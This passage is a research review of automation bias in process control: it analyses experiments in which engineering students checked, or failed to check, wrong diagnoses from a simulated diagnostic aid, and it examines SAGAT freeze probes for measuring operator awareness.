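Suppose a check takes 15 seconds and the loss is the extra time the operator spends controlling the system by hand. The numbers below are invented.

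| Aid is right | Loss from a wrong repair | Check catches the error | Expected saving per check | Worth 15 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 seconds | 90% | 5.4 seconds | No |
| 95% | 600 seconds | 90% | 27 seconds | Yes |
| 99% | 600 seconds | 90% | 5.4 seconds | No |
| 95% | 600 seconds | 30% | 9 seconds | No |

An operator who skips the check in the first row loses nothing on average. A more reliable aid also makes checking less worthwhile, which is a problem for anyone who relies on human checks to catch the rare failure of a very good system. In the last row, the operator performs the check but usually misses the error, so the time is mostly wasted.

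The verification score doesn't account for the effort of checking or the consequences of a wrong repair. In the first experiment, the aid was right in 18 of 19 cases (about 95%), and the students received a flat fee of €70, so a wrong repair meant only some extra work for them. From their point of view, skipping some checks may have made sense. But the experimenters had told them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair, so a low score shows only that a student checked less than instructed.

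### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether students who had seen a diagnostic aid fail would check it more carefully. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the procedure. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training, so no alarm came on for those two. These students had to write down every fault they found, and the experimenter reviewed the records with them after each 20-minute unit to make sure they knew about the failures. For the other students, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

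The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

Students who had experienced missed alarms in training watched the system more closely when nothing seemed to be wrong. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, they opened an average of 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the students who had only been warned. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the first group failed to notice it in time, compared with 80% of the second. At the second missed fault, when both groups had experienced a missed alarm, the figures were 18% and 22%.

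None of this carried over to the diagnoses. Both groups opened only about 60% of the readings relevant to checking the diagnoses. At the end, 74% of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis, in almost equal numbers from each group.

The wrong diagnosis came last, after every student had experienced two missed alarms in the test, so the comparison of commission errors was between students who had experienced two and students who had experienced four. Students' checks of the first nine diagnoses are better evidence, because only one group had seen the aid fail by then. The groups did not differ in those checks either, but with about a dozen students in each, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

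About 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had left some of the necessary readings unopened. The other 20%, who must have been three or four people, had opened everything they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. The students who followed it had also checked less on the first nine faults, opening 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who later caught the error.

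The Berlin group had already tried the opposite training, in which the aid detected every fault but sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues report that students who had met wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. However, they did not watch the system any more closely when no alarm was on. Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function that failed. If so, training meant to prevent both omission and commission errors would have to include both kinds of failure.

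In the group's other 2008 study, which again exposed operators to rare failures in training, far fewer operators made commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report a share of 21%, and say that operators who had already experienced a failure were less inclined to approve diagnoses without proper checks. Nobody has given a good explanation for the gap between 21% and 74%, though the kind of failure in training may account for part of it. Both figures come from small experiments with a single critical event per person, so neither is a reliable estimate of how often operators would follow a wrong diagnosis in general.

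### Students who opened everything

In 2012, Manzey and colleagues reported an experiment in which incomplete checking explained much less. They divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault unaided. The second group's aid only named the fault, the third group's also listed the actions to take, and the fourth group's also carried out those actions once the student had approved them. Each student worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. The aids were available in the second, third and fourth blocks, where they gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one for an additional fault at the end of the fourth block.

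Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without one, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly from the readings alone. The fault was therefore not especially hard for students with this training, and the 18 went wrong because of the aid's diagnosis.

Up to that point, the aided students had opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share did not fall from block to block. It was 97.6% for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex.

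Of the 18 students who sent the wrong order, 11 had first opened every reading they needed, and seven had skipped at least one. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly from those who rejected it in how much they had opened.

In the missed-alarm study, the proportions were roughly reversed. One likely reason is that the students in 2012 checked more thoroughly. If nearly everyone opens nearly every reading, few errors can come from unopened readings. The share of commission errors due to incomplete checking therefore depends on how thoroughly people in a given job check, so one experiment cannot measure it for all operators. A hospital or airline that gets its staff to open every reading should expect the remaining errors to be of the other kinds.

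The researchers then compared how long the students had spent on each reading. While the aid was right, the students who would later catch its error spent as long on each reading as those who would not. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than before, while the others kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues conclude that the second group had looked at the readings without taking in what they showed.

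This reading is plausible, and it fits Mosier's finding that pilots take longer to diagnose a problem when they notice conflicting indications. But the comparison includes all the students who made the error, even the seven who had not opened everything. Those seven may have seen less contradictory information and so had less reason to slow down, which would have lowered the group's average time. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about the 11 who opened everything than it appears to be.

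Manzey and colleagues also take the steady pace as evidence against discounting. But one would also expect a steady pace from a student who noticed the conflict and immediately sided with the aid, as a student might well do after the aid had been right 18 times in a row.

### Aids that do more of the work

The aid that carried out the repair did not produce more commission errors than the aid that only named the fault. Manzey and colleagues had expected it to, because it leaves the operator with less to do. With the aid that named the fault, 43% of students made a commission error, compared with 50% with the one that also listed actions and 36% with the one that carried them out. Each group had 14 students, so one student's decision changes a percentage by seven points, and the experiment could have missed all but a large effect.

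Other experiments did find an effect. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wing or the tail. When the aid was wrong, pilots often followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only reported where the ice was. Ericka Rovira and colleagues found a similar result in 2007 with military command decisions.

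In Berlin, students with the more automated aid accepted correct diagnoses faster, after about 21 seconds instead of 28, although all three groups received the same diagnoses. For the most complex faults, they usually opened the necessary readings but left out the interventions that would have shown which of two diagnoses was right. They were also the only students who never had to carry out such interventions after a repair order, and the researchers suggest that they got used to leaving these to the aid and so left them out when checking too. If so, an operator can become less thorough about one kind of check because the job no longer requires the same actions elsewhere.

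An earlier AutoCAMS experiment, from 2002, found the opposite. Students with the most automated aid spent more time on cross-checks than the others. But that aid waited for a fixed interval before acting, during which the student could veto its plan, so approving it quickly would not have saved time. When an aid acts as soon as the operator approves, checking delays the repair.

### What a click leaves out

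The log records that a reading was on the screen and for how long, but not whether the student looked at it. A student may open the nitrogen flow reading and spend the ten seconds it is displayed watching for the icon that appears at random intervals.

Eye tracking would close part of this gap, because it can show whether someone looked at the figure, though not whether they took it in. In a 2007 simulator study that Manzey and colleagues cite, pilots looked at the display showing their flight management system's current mode and still acted as if it were in another mode.

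Timing has a similar weakness, because a long look may mean that a student noticed a conflict, or only that the student was puzzled, distracted or slow. The best feature of the 2012 analysis is its comparison with each group's own earlier pace, which rules out the idea that some students were always slower. But the analysis still relies on inferring thought from behaviour, and because it compares groups, it can't classify the 11 students individually.

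### Tired operators made fewer errors

If commission errors come from a lack of attention, tired operators should make more of them. The Berlin group tested this with 32 engineering students, who each worked one session during the day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid either only named the fault or also carried out the repair. It gave one wrong diagnosis, in the second session, which was during the day for 16 students and at night for the other 16.

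Seven of the 16 students followed the wrong recommendation by day, close to the rate in the 2012 experiment, but only one of the 16 did at night.

Tired students working at night opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer before they sent a repair order. They also rated the work as more effortful and responded more slowly to the icon in the secondary task as the night went on. Apparently they knew they might make mistakes and put the diagnoses ahead of less important work. The researchers had expected tired students to check less, because people in earlier studies of sleep loss had gathered less information.

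The effect rests on a difference of six students, so it is weak evidence that tiredness makes operators safer. The task was fairly undemanding, which left the students room for extra effort, and clicking on readings may have helped them stay awake. Students with the more automated aid also had more trouble at night when they had to go back to diagnosing faults by hand.

The daytime results are more informative about the cause of the errors. On the earlier, correct diagnoses, the seven students who later made the error had opened 75.5% of the necessary readings, compared with 94.9% for the nine who caught it, and the seven had checked less as the session went on. When the wrong diagnosis appeared, they opened an average of 61.5% of the necessary readings, while the nine who caught the error opened all of them. Incomplete checking was therefore again an important cause of the errors in this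 experiment, even though the experiment in which most of those who erred had opened everything used the same kind of task and student.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Clegg, Wickens and colleagues (2015), in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, tested the effect of time of day alone. They had 49 students work with AutoCAMS at 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone awake beforehand. After two blocks with correct advice, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis and wrong instructions for managing the fault. In the last block it gave no advice. An alarm signalled every fault, so the students never had to detect one themselves.

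| Advice from the aid | Share of repair orders that were correct | Time the affected gas was out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.89 | 85 seconds |
| Wrong | 0.17 | 177 seconds |
| None | 0.66 | 130 seconds |

The figure of 0.17 is the number of correct repair orders divided by all repair orders. A student who first followed the aid and then found the right repair would score 0.5, so the figure does not mean that 83% of the students made a commission error. Students still did far worse with wrong advice than with none.

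The order of events may explain part of the difference. The wrong advice always came before the missing advice, so by the last block the students had already seen the aid fail and had practised coping with a failure. A fairer test would give one group wrong advice and another group no advice, in each case as their first failure. The 2012 experiment in Berlin offers a rough check, because its unaided students had never depended on an aid that then failed. They diagnosed the critical fault correctly in 93% of cases, compared with 57% for students who received wrong advice. That gap is in the same direction as the one Clegg and colleagues found, but smaller.

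Wrong advice can do more harm than no advice because it gives operators a diagnosis without their having to open any readings. Otherwise they have to open readings to find the fault, and the students in this experiment did take more diagnostic steps when they had no advice. A wrong diagnosis also leads operators to expect particular readings, which could make an abnormal figure easier to overlook.

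The students who worked at five in the morning checked more than the afternoon group, much like the sleepless students in Berlin. They opened more readings before the first failure. They also took more diagnostic steps when the advice was wrong than when it had been right, while the afternoon group took the same number in both cases. Yet the morning group's diagnoses were no more accurate.

Their training may be the reason. They had learned the system from a 30-to-40-minute slide presentation, followed by five minutes of practice, two or three days before the test. The Berlin students had spent at least one session of several hours on it and passed a test. Even without misleading advice, Clegg and colleagues' students sent many wrong repair orders. Some of them may have read the gauges correctly but not known what the figures implied, in which case more checking would not have helped.

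### Attention as a common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* proposes that complacency and automation bias have a common basis in attention. According to the review, complacency arises when an operator has several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Its model also explains most kinds of automation bias by a withdrawal of attention, in which an operator either skips a reading altogether or opens it without taking in its contents. How much attention is withdrawn depends on the person, the situation and the automated system.

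Manzey and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each correct diagnosis by the aid raises the operator's trust, higher trust leads to less checking, and the lack of bad consequences reinforces the reduced checking. The loop can last longer when the aid is more reliable. A failure of the aid starts the opposite process, which they expected to be much stronger.

Click logs support parts of this account. Students who had checked little while the aid was right were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, in both the missed-alarm study and the daytime sessions of the sleep-loss experiment. The sleepless students evidently shifted attention from one task to another. The students who erred in 2012 kept a steady pace, as one would expect if they had stopped attending to the figures.

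The evidence for the loop is mixed. If the loop exists, checking should decline during a run of correct diagnoses. The rested students who later made the error did check less and less, but the 2012 students as a whole opened as many necessary readings in the third aided block as in the first. Checking also did not decline over the first nine faults of the missed-alarm study. A few hours in a laboratory may be too short for a process that would take months or years at work.

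The evidence on competition between tasks is weaker. Every AutoCAMS experiment gave the students other tasks, but none of those described here varied the amount of other work, so they do not test the central claim about multiple tasks. One result counts against that claim. In 2012, the students whose aid carried out the repairs reported the greatest drop in workload. They had the most attention to spare, yet they were the ones who left out interventions when checking complex faults. Perhaps they had come to regard such interventions as the aid's job.

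In the missed-alarm study, Bahner and colleagues found that students who overlooked the missed faults were no more likely than others to follow the wrong diagnosis, and they concluded that omission and commission errors are independent. This is a problem for the idea that both errors come from a general readiness to stop attending to automation, because the same people should then make both. The attention model can still fit the result if operators withdraw attention separately from each function they have come to trust, but researchers would then have to explain trust in each function and couldn't rely on a general tendency in the person. With 23 students, a modest link could have gone unnoticed.

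Discounting fits the model least well, because a student who reads a gauge, understands it and still follows the wrong recommendation has paid attention. If many of the students who opened everything did this, inattention could explain only part of the problem. The logs don't show how many did, so in their second experiment Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked the students what they had seen.

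## Questions put to operators right after they followed a wrong diagnosis

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tried to find out why students could open every reading they needed and still approve a wrong diagnosis. They gave 88 engineering students the most automated of their aids, which carried out the repair as soon as a student confirmed its diagnosis. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The simulation stopped when the student confirmed or rejected it, and the student then answered questions about their check of the diagnosis. Of the eleven students who confirmed it, only one had opened all the evidence against it and could say what that evidence was.

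### Training, groups and the stop

*Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same experiment, describes the training in more detail. The students first spent about four hours learning to identify and repair seven faults in AutoCAMS without an aid. The next day they had to pass a 45-minute test to stay in the experiment. They first used the aid on the third day, in a short practice run in which it was always right.

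The researchers then divided them into four groups of 22. Two groups received five correct diagnoses, in a single 30-minute block, before the critical wrong one. The other two received 20, in four blocks. In one group of each pair, the session also began with a wrong diagnosis, so the critical one was the second wrong diagnosis these students had seen. Everyone expected five blocks, so nobody could tell when the last diagnosis was coming.

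Stopping the simulation at the decision had a clear advantage over a debriefing at the end, because the students answered before they could learn that the diagnosis was wrong. Normally they would have found out when the alarm stayed red after the repair. The pilots who remembered signs of fire that had never appeared, by contrast, answered after a whole flight. The students had also seen the readings more recently. Students with this aid in the first experiment took about 21 seconds to deal with a correct diagnosis, and if these students worked at a similar pace, they had seen the readings less than half a minute before the simulation stopped.

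### How each error got its cause

The questionnaire asked for three things:

- which diagnosis the aid had proposed;
- which readings the student had opened to check it;
- what the critical relations between those readings were.

The last question matters because some faults resemble each other so closely that only the relation between two readings tells them apart.

The researchers combined the answers with the click log in the following way:

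1. If the student rejected the diagnosis, there was no commission error to explain.
2. If the student confirmed it without first opening every necessary reading, the cause was incomplete checking.
3. If the student had opened every necessary reading but could not report correctly what they showed, the cause was looking without seeing.
4. If the student had opened every necessary reading and could report the contradiction, the cause was discounting.

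| Cause | Students | Share of the 11 errors | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | 6 | 55% | 23.4% to 83.3% |
| Looking without seeing | 4 | 36% | 10.9% to 69.2% |
| Discounting | 1 | 9% | 0.2% to 41.3% |

The intervals give the underlying shares that would be reasonably compatible with each count if the 11 errors were a random sample of such errors. They are very wide. Incomplete checking could account for less than a quarter of such errors or more than four-fifths, and discounting could account for as many as two in five. The ranking is also uncertain, because if the two causes were equally common, seven errors would still split six to one or more unevenly about one time in eight.

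The split between students who opened all the readings and those who did not is a little firmer, because the first experiment provides a second count. In that experiment, 11 of the 18 students who erred had opened all the readings, compared with five of 11 in the second. Together that makes 16 of 29, or 55%, with an interval from 36% to 74%. The pooled figure is only a rough guide, because the two experiments differed in training and in the aids used, but it suggests that opening all the readings is far from a guarantee against error in this kind of task. The questionnaire covers only the second experiment, so the evidence on what students knew when they had opened all the readings and still erred comes from five people.

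The procedure also makes discounting hard to detect. It counts every student who skipped a reading as an incomplete checker, even if they had already seen and overruled the decisive one, and Manzey and colleagues do not say how many of the six could report a contradiction. It classes students who opened everything as looking without seeing if they gave a single wrong or missing answer. The one in 11 counted as having discounted the evidence is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

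Even that one case is doubtful. The student knew all the contradictory information when he answered the questions, but he could not give a clear reason for following the aid. If he had weighed the evidence and sided with the aid, he would probably have had a reason, such as the aid's good record. Perhaps he had read the figures correctly but did not compare them with the diagnosis until he reached the question about how they were related. In that case, he had perceived the evidence when he followed the aid, but comprehended it only because of the question.

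### Three reports of a normal nitrogen flow

Three of the four students classed as looking without seeing made the same mistake. They had opened the nitrogen flow reading, which was much lower than standard, but said the flow had been standard, as it would have been if the aid had been right. Three random misreadings would be unlikely to all match the diagnosis, so the diagnosis probably influenced their answers, though it is hard to tell when it did so.

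During the check, a student who expected a standard flow may have opened the reading, glanced at it and taken it for standard. Manzey and colleagues prefer this interpretation, and it is the only one that fully fits the term "looking without seeing".

The student may instead have read the low figure correctly, forgotten it, and inferred an answer from the diagnosis. Ward and Scholl (2015) describe a similar problem in laboratory research on inattentional blindness: people questioned after an unexpected event may have seen it but kept only a visual trace that has since disappeared. The problem is less severe in Berlin, where students opened the reading deliberately and could look at it for up to ten seconds. But students also forget figures they have had ample time to read, particularly when the figures seem unimportant.

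A third possibility is that the student knew the flow was low, confirmed the diagnosis anyway, and adjusted the account afterwards. The error would then be a case of discounting. The student may have sincerely believed the adjusted account, as the pilots believed their false memories of fire. Students in the short groups had expected four more blocks, so an abrupt stop just after they confirmed a diagnosis may have made them suspect a mistake and given them a reason to describe the check as sound.

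The questionnaire may have made reconstruction easier. If the students answered the questions in the order the researchers list them, they had to name the aid's diagnosis just before describing the readings, so the false diagnosis would have been fresh in their minds. Asking about the readings first would have reduced this risk.

The students who erred in the first experiment did not slow down, which is some evidence against their having known about the contradiction and adjusted their accounts later. Their pace does not show whether they misread a figure or read it without comparing it with the diagnosis, since neither would take longer than usual.

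The fourth student differs somewhat from the other three. The log showed that he had looked at two readings, but he could not recall the critical relation between them. Manzey and colleagues do not say whether he remembered the two values. He may have taken in each value but not worked out how they were related. If so, a display that showed the relation directly might have helped him, but one that only made each number larger would not have.

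Two small changes to the design would narrow the possible explanations. First, the experimenters could stop some students after they had opened the nitrogen reading but before they had confirmed or rejected anything. If these students also reported a standard flow, the need to justify a decision could not be the explanation, because they would not yet have made one. Second, the experimenters could ask other students, after a correct diagnosis, about a reading whose value they could not infer from that diagnosis. Poor answers would suggest that students in this task often fail to take in or retain what they open, whether or not the aid is wrong.

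### Noticing and remembering

Of the five students who opened all the readings and still followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. For comparison, the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis answered the same questions, and only four of them could not do so.

Chance is a poor explanation for that difference. If gaps had been equally likely in both groups, the probability of at least four of the five having them would have been about 1 in 5,000. The comparison also shows that the questions were not too hard for students with this training.

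Participants in any study of this kind may answer carelessly. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people said whether they had noticed anything and then judged where the object had been. Of those who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing, 18 (8.8%) were also highly confident about which side it had been on. A reviewer of the paper thought such contradictory answers suggested measurement error. Carelessness at that rate might account for one of the Berlin students' answers, but it is unlikely to account for four out of five.

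The comparison still does not show what the four had taken in, because noticing a conflict improves memory for the evidence. A student who sees that the nitrogen flow is too low is likely to look at the reading for longer, think about what it should have been, and use it as the reason for rejecting the diagnosis, all of which make it easier to remember. A student who remembers rejecting the diagnosis for that reason can also infer that the flow was low.

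The Berlin results would look much the same if every student had read the nitrogen figure correctly at first, but only some had compared it with the aid's diagnosis and noticed the contradiction. Those students would remember the figure and reject the diagnosis, while many of the others would forget it and confirm the diagnosis.

It would be fairer to compare how well students remembered readings that agreed with the aid, because noticing the conflict helps less in remembering those. If the students who erred also remembered these readings poorly, they had probably paid little attention to the whole check. If they remembered them as well as everyone else, the problem would be specific to the reading that contradicted what they expected. The test would need readings that students could not infer from the diagnosis.

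According to the log, at least four students had carried out a complete check, but the questionnaire showed that they did not have the decisive information moments later. A log of completed checks is therefore not proof that an operator knows what the checks revealed. A supervisor deciding whether to trust an operator's approval may care more about this than about whether the operator never took in the information or forgot it within half a minute.

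### After an earlier failure

Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Manzey and colleagues conclude that experiencing a failure directly may be an effective way to prevent this error. Their chi-squared test gives p < 0.03 for the difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives p = 0.049, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

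| Correct diagnoses before the critical failure | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

Almost all of the difference comes from the short sessions. After five correct diagnoses, the counts were six and none. After 20, they were three and two, which is no evidence of a benefit. The protection may fade as correct diagnoses accumulate, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a lasting benefit.

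A longer run of correct diagnoses also did not make students who had never seen a failure more likely to follow the wrong one. Six of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 after 20. The researchers had expected the opposite because they proposed a feedback loop in which trust rises and checking falls. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the loop.

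The researchers asked students to rate their trust in the aid from 1 to 10. They asked this together with 17 other questions about trust and reliability so that its purpose would not be obvious. They compared only the two long groups.

Students who had seen no failure began with fairly high trust, which rose over the first three blocks and then fell sharply after the critical failure, to slightly below where it had started. In the group that saw a failure at the start, trust was still much reduced at the end of the first block, after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next two blocks but never reached the other group's level. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

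Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. The ratings do not quite support this number. The students gave them before each block and at the end of the session, so the last rating before the second failure followed only 15 correct diagnoses.

Students who had seen an early failure also checked more. While the aid was right, they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% in the group that had seen no failure. This difference lasted through all four blocks, even as trust recovered, so trust ratings would have been a poor guide to how thoroughly these students were checking. In the other group, trust rose for three blocks without a significant fall in checking. The groups did not differ in the time they spent on checks.

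The researchers also say that the near-perfect checking lowered the chance of a commission error. But they compared checking between the long groups, which made almost the same number of errors. The large difference in errors was between the short groups, and they report no comparison of checking for those. The experiment therefore does not show that an early failure prevents errors by making people check more, though that may well be true.

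It is also unclear which of the three causes an early failure prevents. Manzey and colleagues do not report the causes separately for each group, and the students who had seen a failure made only two errors, too few for a breakdown to mean much. Opening more readings reduces incomplete checking almost by definition. An early failure might also make people read the figures more carefully, or make them more willing to believe a gauge that contradicts the aid. Either change would prevent errors that opening more readings would not.

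The kind of failure probably matters. The earlier failure in this experiment was a wrong diagnosis, like the critical one. Bahner and colleagues instead used missed alarms in training, which had no effect on commission errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a paper on software that checks prescriptions for errors, lists exposure to failures among the measures that have so far had little success against automation bias. The Berlin result is more encouraging, but it comes mostly from 44 students, and those who met two wrong diagnoses met both within half an hour.

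### Later studies

The 2010 paper by Reichenbach and colleagues reports the same 88 students and the same division of the errors into six, four and one, so the two publications describe a single experiment rather than an original and a replication. None of the later studies below repeated the Berlin procedure, so they cannot confirm or overturn the division. They do show what is hard to interpret when either the log or the questions are missing.

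*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) examined drones that explained their own decisions to a human supervisor. Online participants watched the drones, then answered multiple-choice questions about the conditions that had triggered the drones' decisions, changes in speed and altitude, and whether the drones had acted fairly. They correctly identified 23% of the mission's status when the drones had made a wrong decision and 62.5% when the drones had acted correctly.

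Part of this gap may come from the way the questions worked rather than from a loss of awareness caused by wrong automation. Someone who accepts the drones' explanation will tend to give answers that agree with it, so they will tend to score lower when the drones are wrong, even if they pay the same attention as when the drones are right. The scores therefore measure how much people believed the explanation as well as how much they had seen.

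Five experts in the same study accepted a wrong action and believed that there was a person in the scene when there was not. As with the Berlin students' standard nitrogen flow, the false belief matched what the system had claimed, and it could have arisen in the same ways. The experts might not have examined the scene, might have mistaken something in it for a person, or might have doubted their own eyes and deferred to the drone. The study concludes that explanations made automation bias worse. If so, explanations may be particularly effective at giving operators false expectations, but the experts' answers do not show at which of these three points the expectation affected them.

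*Check the box!*, a study of an AI system for selecting job applicants, recorded checking behaviour in more detail, including the time participants spent on each level of information, their clicks and the pages they visited. In the first task, participants warned about possible system errors spent an average of 121 seconds on the second level of information, compared with 234 seconds in the control group. Yet they clicked slightly more often there, 33 times instead of 28. The times varied so much within each group that the averages are only approximate, but the warned participants checked less when judged by time and at least as much when judged by clicks. Neither measure shows what participants had taken in, though the Berlin researchers at least compared the logged clicks with a list of the readings that each diagnosis required.

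The ambiguity remains in much larger samples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably.

The effect of effort could mean that people looked less carefully because they did not want to find more work. It could equally mean that they saw the mistake and left it because correcting it was a nuisance. On the definitions used here, people who did this discounted the evidence because they had too little reason to act on it, although they did not trust the aid more than their own judgement. The same report gives two general reasons why people follow wrong advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they think the system is superior to themselves. Neither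 describes an annotator who knowingly leaves a mistake to save effort. This explanation is less likely to apply to the Berlin experiment, because a wrong repair would have left the student with more work.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants first made an identification themselves and then received a recommendation from a decision support system. The researchers counted it as automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong recommendation. In both groups, this was less common than the opposite error of rejecting correct advice.

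Because these participants answered before they saw the advice, it cannot have replaced their first look at the evidence. A switch therefore looks more like discounting than most of the Berlin errors do. But the participants who switched may have known very different amounts, and the switched answer does not show this. A person who had identified the object with confidence gave up good evidence by switching, while a person who had guessed gave up almost nothing and may have had good reason to prefer the system's answer. To separate them, an experimenter would have to ask how sure they were before the recommendation appeared, and what they had seen that supported their first answer.

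## Freezing the task to ask what the operator knows

Manzey and colleagues stopped their simulation once, right after the decision they wanted to explain. Mica Endsley developed the best-known method of questioning operators during a task, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in the late 1980s. The experimenter stops the task at unpredictable times to sample what operators know over a whole session. Random stops are poorly suited to studying commission errors, because the researcher wants to know what an operator knew around one wrong recommendation.

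### How SAGAT works

Endsley sets out the procedure in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995):

1. The experimenter analyses the task to find out what an operator needs to know, and writes questions that cover all of it.
2. Operators practise answering. Three to five practice freezes are usually enough.
3. The simulation freezes at a random time and every display goes blank. By an informal rule, no freeze comes in the first three to five minutes or within a minute of another.
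4. Operators answer a random selection of the questions, and guess if they are unsure.
5. The task resumes after a fixed time, however many questions they have answered.
6. The experimenter compares each answer with the state of the simulation at the freeze, which the computer has recorded.

A numerical answer is correct if it is within a set tolerance, such as 10 mph of an aircraft's true ground speed. The computer may not have answers to questions about comprehension and projection, so an expert with access to all the information supplies them. A blank answer counts as wrong.

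Gonzalez and Wimisberg (2007), in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Decision Making*, wrote 18 questions for a simulated water plant, where the player opens pumps to move water through chains of tanks before a series of deadlines. To test perception, they asked players to click on the tanks that contained water. To test comprehension, they asked how long was left before the next deadline, and to test projection, they asked how many more gallons the player expected to miss at that deadline. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø, writing in Garland and Endsley's volume, adapted SAGAT to nuclear control rooms by asking about trends instead of values. For example, they asked whether the pressuriser level had increased, decreased or stayed the same compared with the recent past.

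The table shows how one freeze in the Berlin life-support simulation would be scored. The freeze comes just after a student has approved a wrong diagnosis, which implies that the nitrogen flow is standard. The questions and figures are invented.

| Level | Question | State at the freeze | Accepted | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the nitrogen flow, as a percentage of standard? | 40% | 30% to 50% | 100% | Wrong |
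| Perception | Is the cabin pressure falling, steady or rising? | Falling | Falling | Falling | Right |
| Perception | How full is the oxygen tank? | 62% | 57% to 67% | None | Wrong |
| Comprehension | Does the nitrogen flow fit the diagnosis? | No | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Projection | Will this repair turn the alarm green? | No | No | Yes | Wrong |

The student scores one out of five, but the pattern of answers is more informative than the total. The last two answers make sense if the student believed the flow was at 100%, so that one misperception probably accounts for three of the wrong answers. A student who answered 40%, yes and yes would have perceived the low flow but failed to comprehend what it meant. A student who answered 40%, no and no would have known that the diagnosis was wrong, and may be a case of discounting.

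Endsley encourages guessing because operators also rely on default values and past experience when they make decisions. Guessing is a problem in a study of wrong advice, because a student who does not know the nitrogen flow can infer a figure from the diagnosis. Asking students how sure they are, or whether they remember seeing the figure, might help separate guesses from misreadings.

The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the true state. In his commentary in the same volume, Charles Billings describes Richard Pew's distinction between ideal awareness, which matches reality perfectly, and attainable awareness, the best anyone could achieve with the information available. If a sensor is defective, a student who reads its display correctly will be wrong about the actual flow. Since a commission error requires available evidence, the experimenter should use the attainable standard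 and score answers against what the displays showed.

### Whether freezes disturb the work

The most common worry about SAGAT has been that freezes change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Endsley tested this in an experiment published in 1995, and as many as three freezes in a 15-minute trial did not harm performance. In another experiment published that year, people could answer questions for up to five or six minutes after a freeze began without any sign that their memory was fading.

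She then tested whether expecting a freeze changes how people behave. Six former military fighter pilots each flew 15 simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. Before five missions, the experimenters told the pilot that they would measure only performance. Before the other ten, they said that they might stop the mission to ask questions, and in five of those they did stop it, once, for two minutes at a random point. Pilots shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions. They lost their own aircraft slightly more often when they expected a stop that never came, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

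Endsley concluded that SAGAT does not intrude on performance, but with six pilots, the test could have missed a moderate effect. Her analysis also treated the 90 missions as independent, so differences in skill between pilots counted as random variation and made any effect of the freezes harder to detect. Kills and losses are also coarse measures. A pilot who expected questions might look at more instruments without shooting down more aircraft, and that change would be enough to spoil the result of a study of commission errors.

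If accuracy stays level for five minutes, people are not steadily forgetting during the freeze, but they may still have lost some details within seconds, before they gave their first answers. This could happen with a reading that a student opened briefly, thought unimportant and closed before the simulation stopped.

Questioning techniques, and SAGAT in particular, nevertheless have the most extensive evidence of validity, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews. The review found 38 tools for measuring situation awareness, most of them with little evidence on how well they work. It also reports concerns about how practical questioning techniques are to use.

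### What a blank display does to the answers

Nadine Sarter and David Woods complained in 1991 that situation awareness had become a common research topic without any consensus on its meaning, as Lloyd Hitchcock recounts in Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994). In the same volume, R. M. Taylor and S. J. Selcon object that researchers reason in a circle when they measure awareness by recall because awareness involves memory, then take good recall as a sign of good awareness. If SAGAT measures only recall, a low score may just mean that the operator has a poor memory.

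Gonzalez and Wimisberg tested how far this is true. Their 36 volunteers each played the water plant game 18 times over three days, with two random two-minute pauses per game. During the pauses, the display went blank for 17 volunteers and stayed visible for the other 19.

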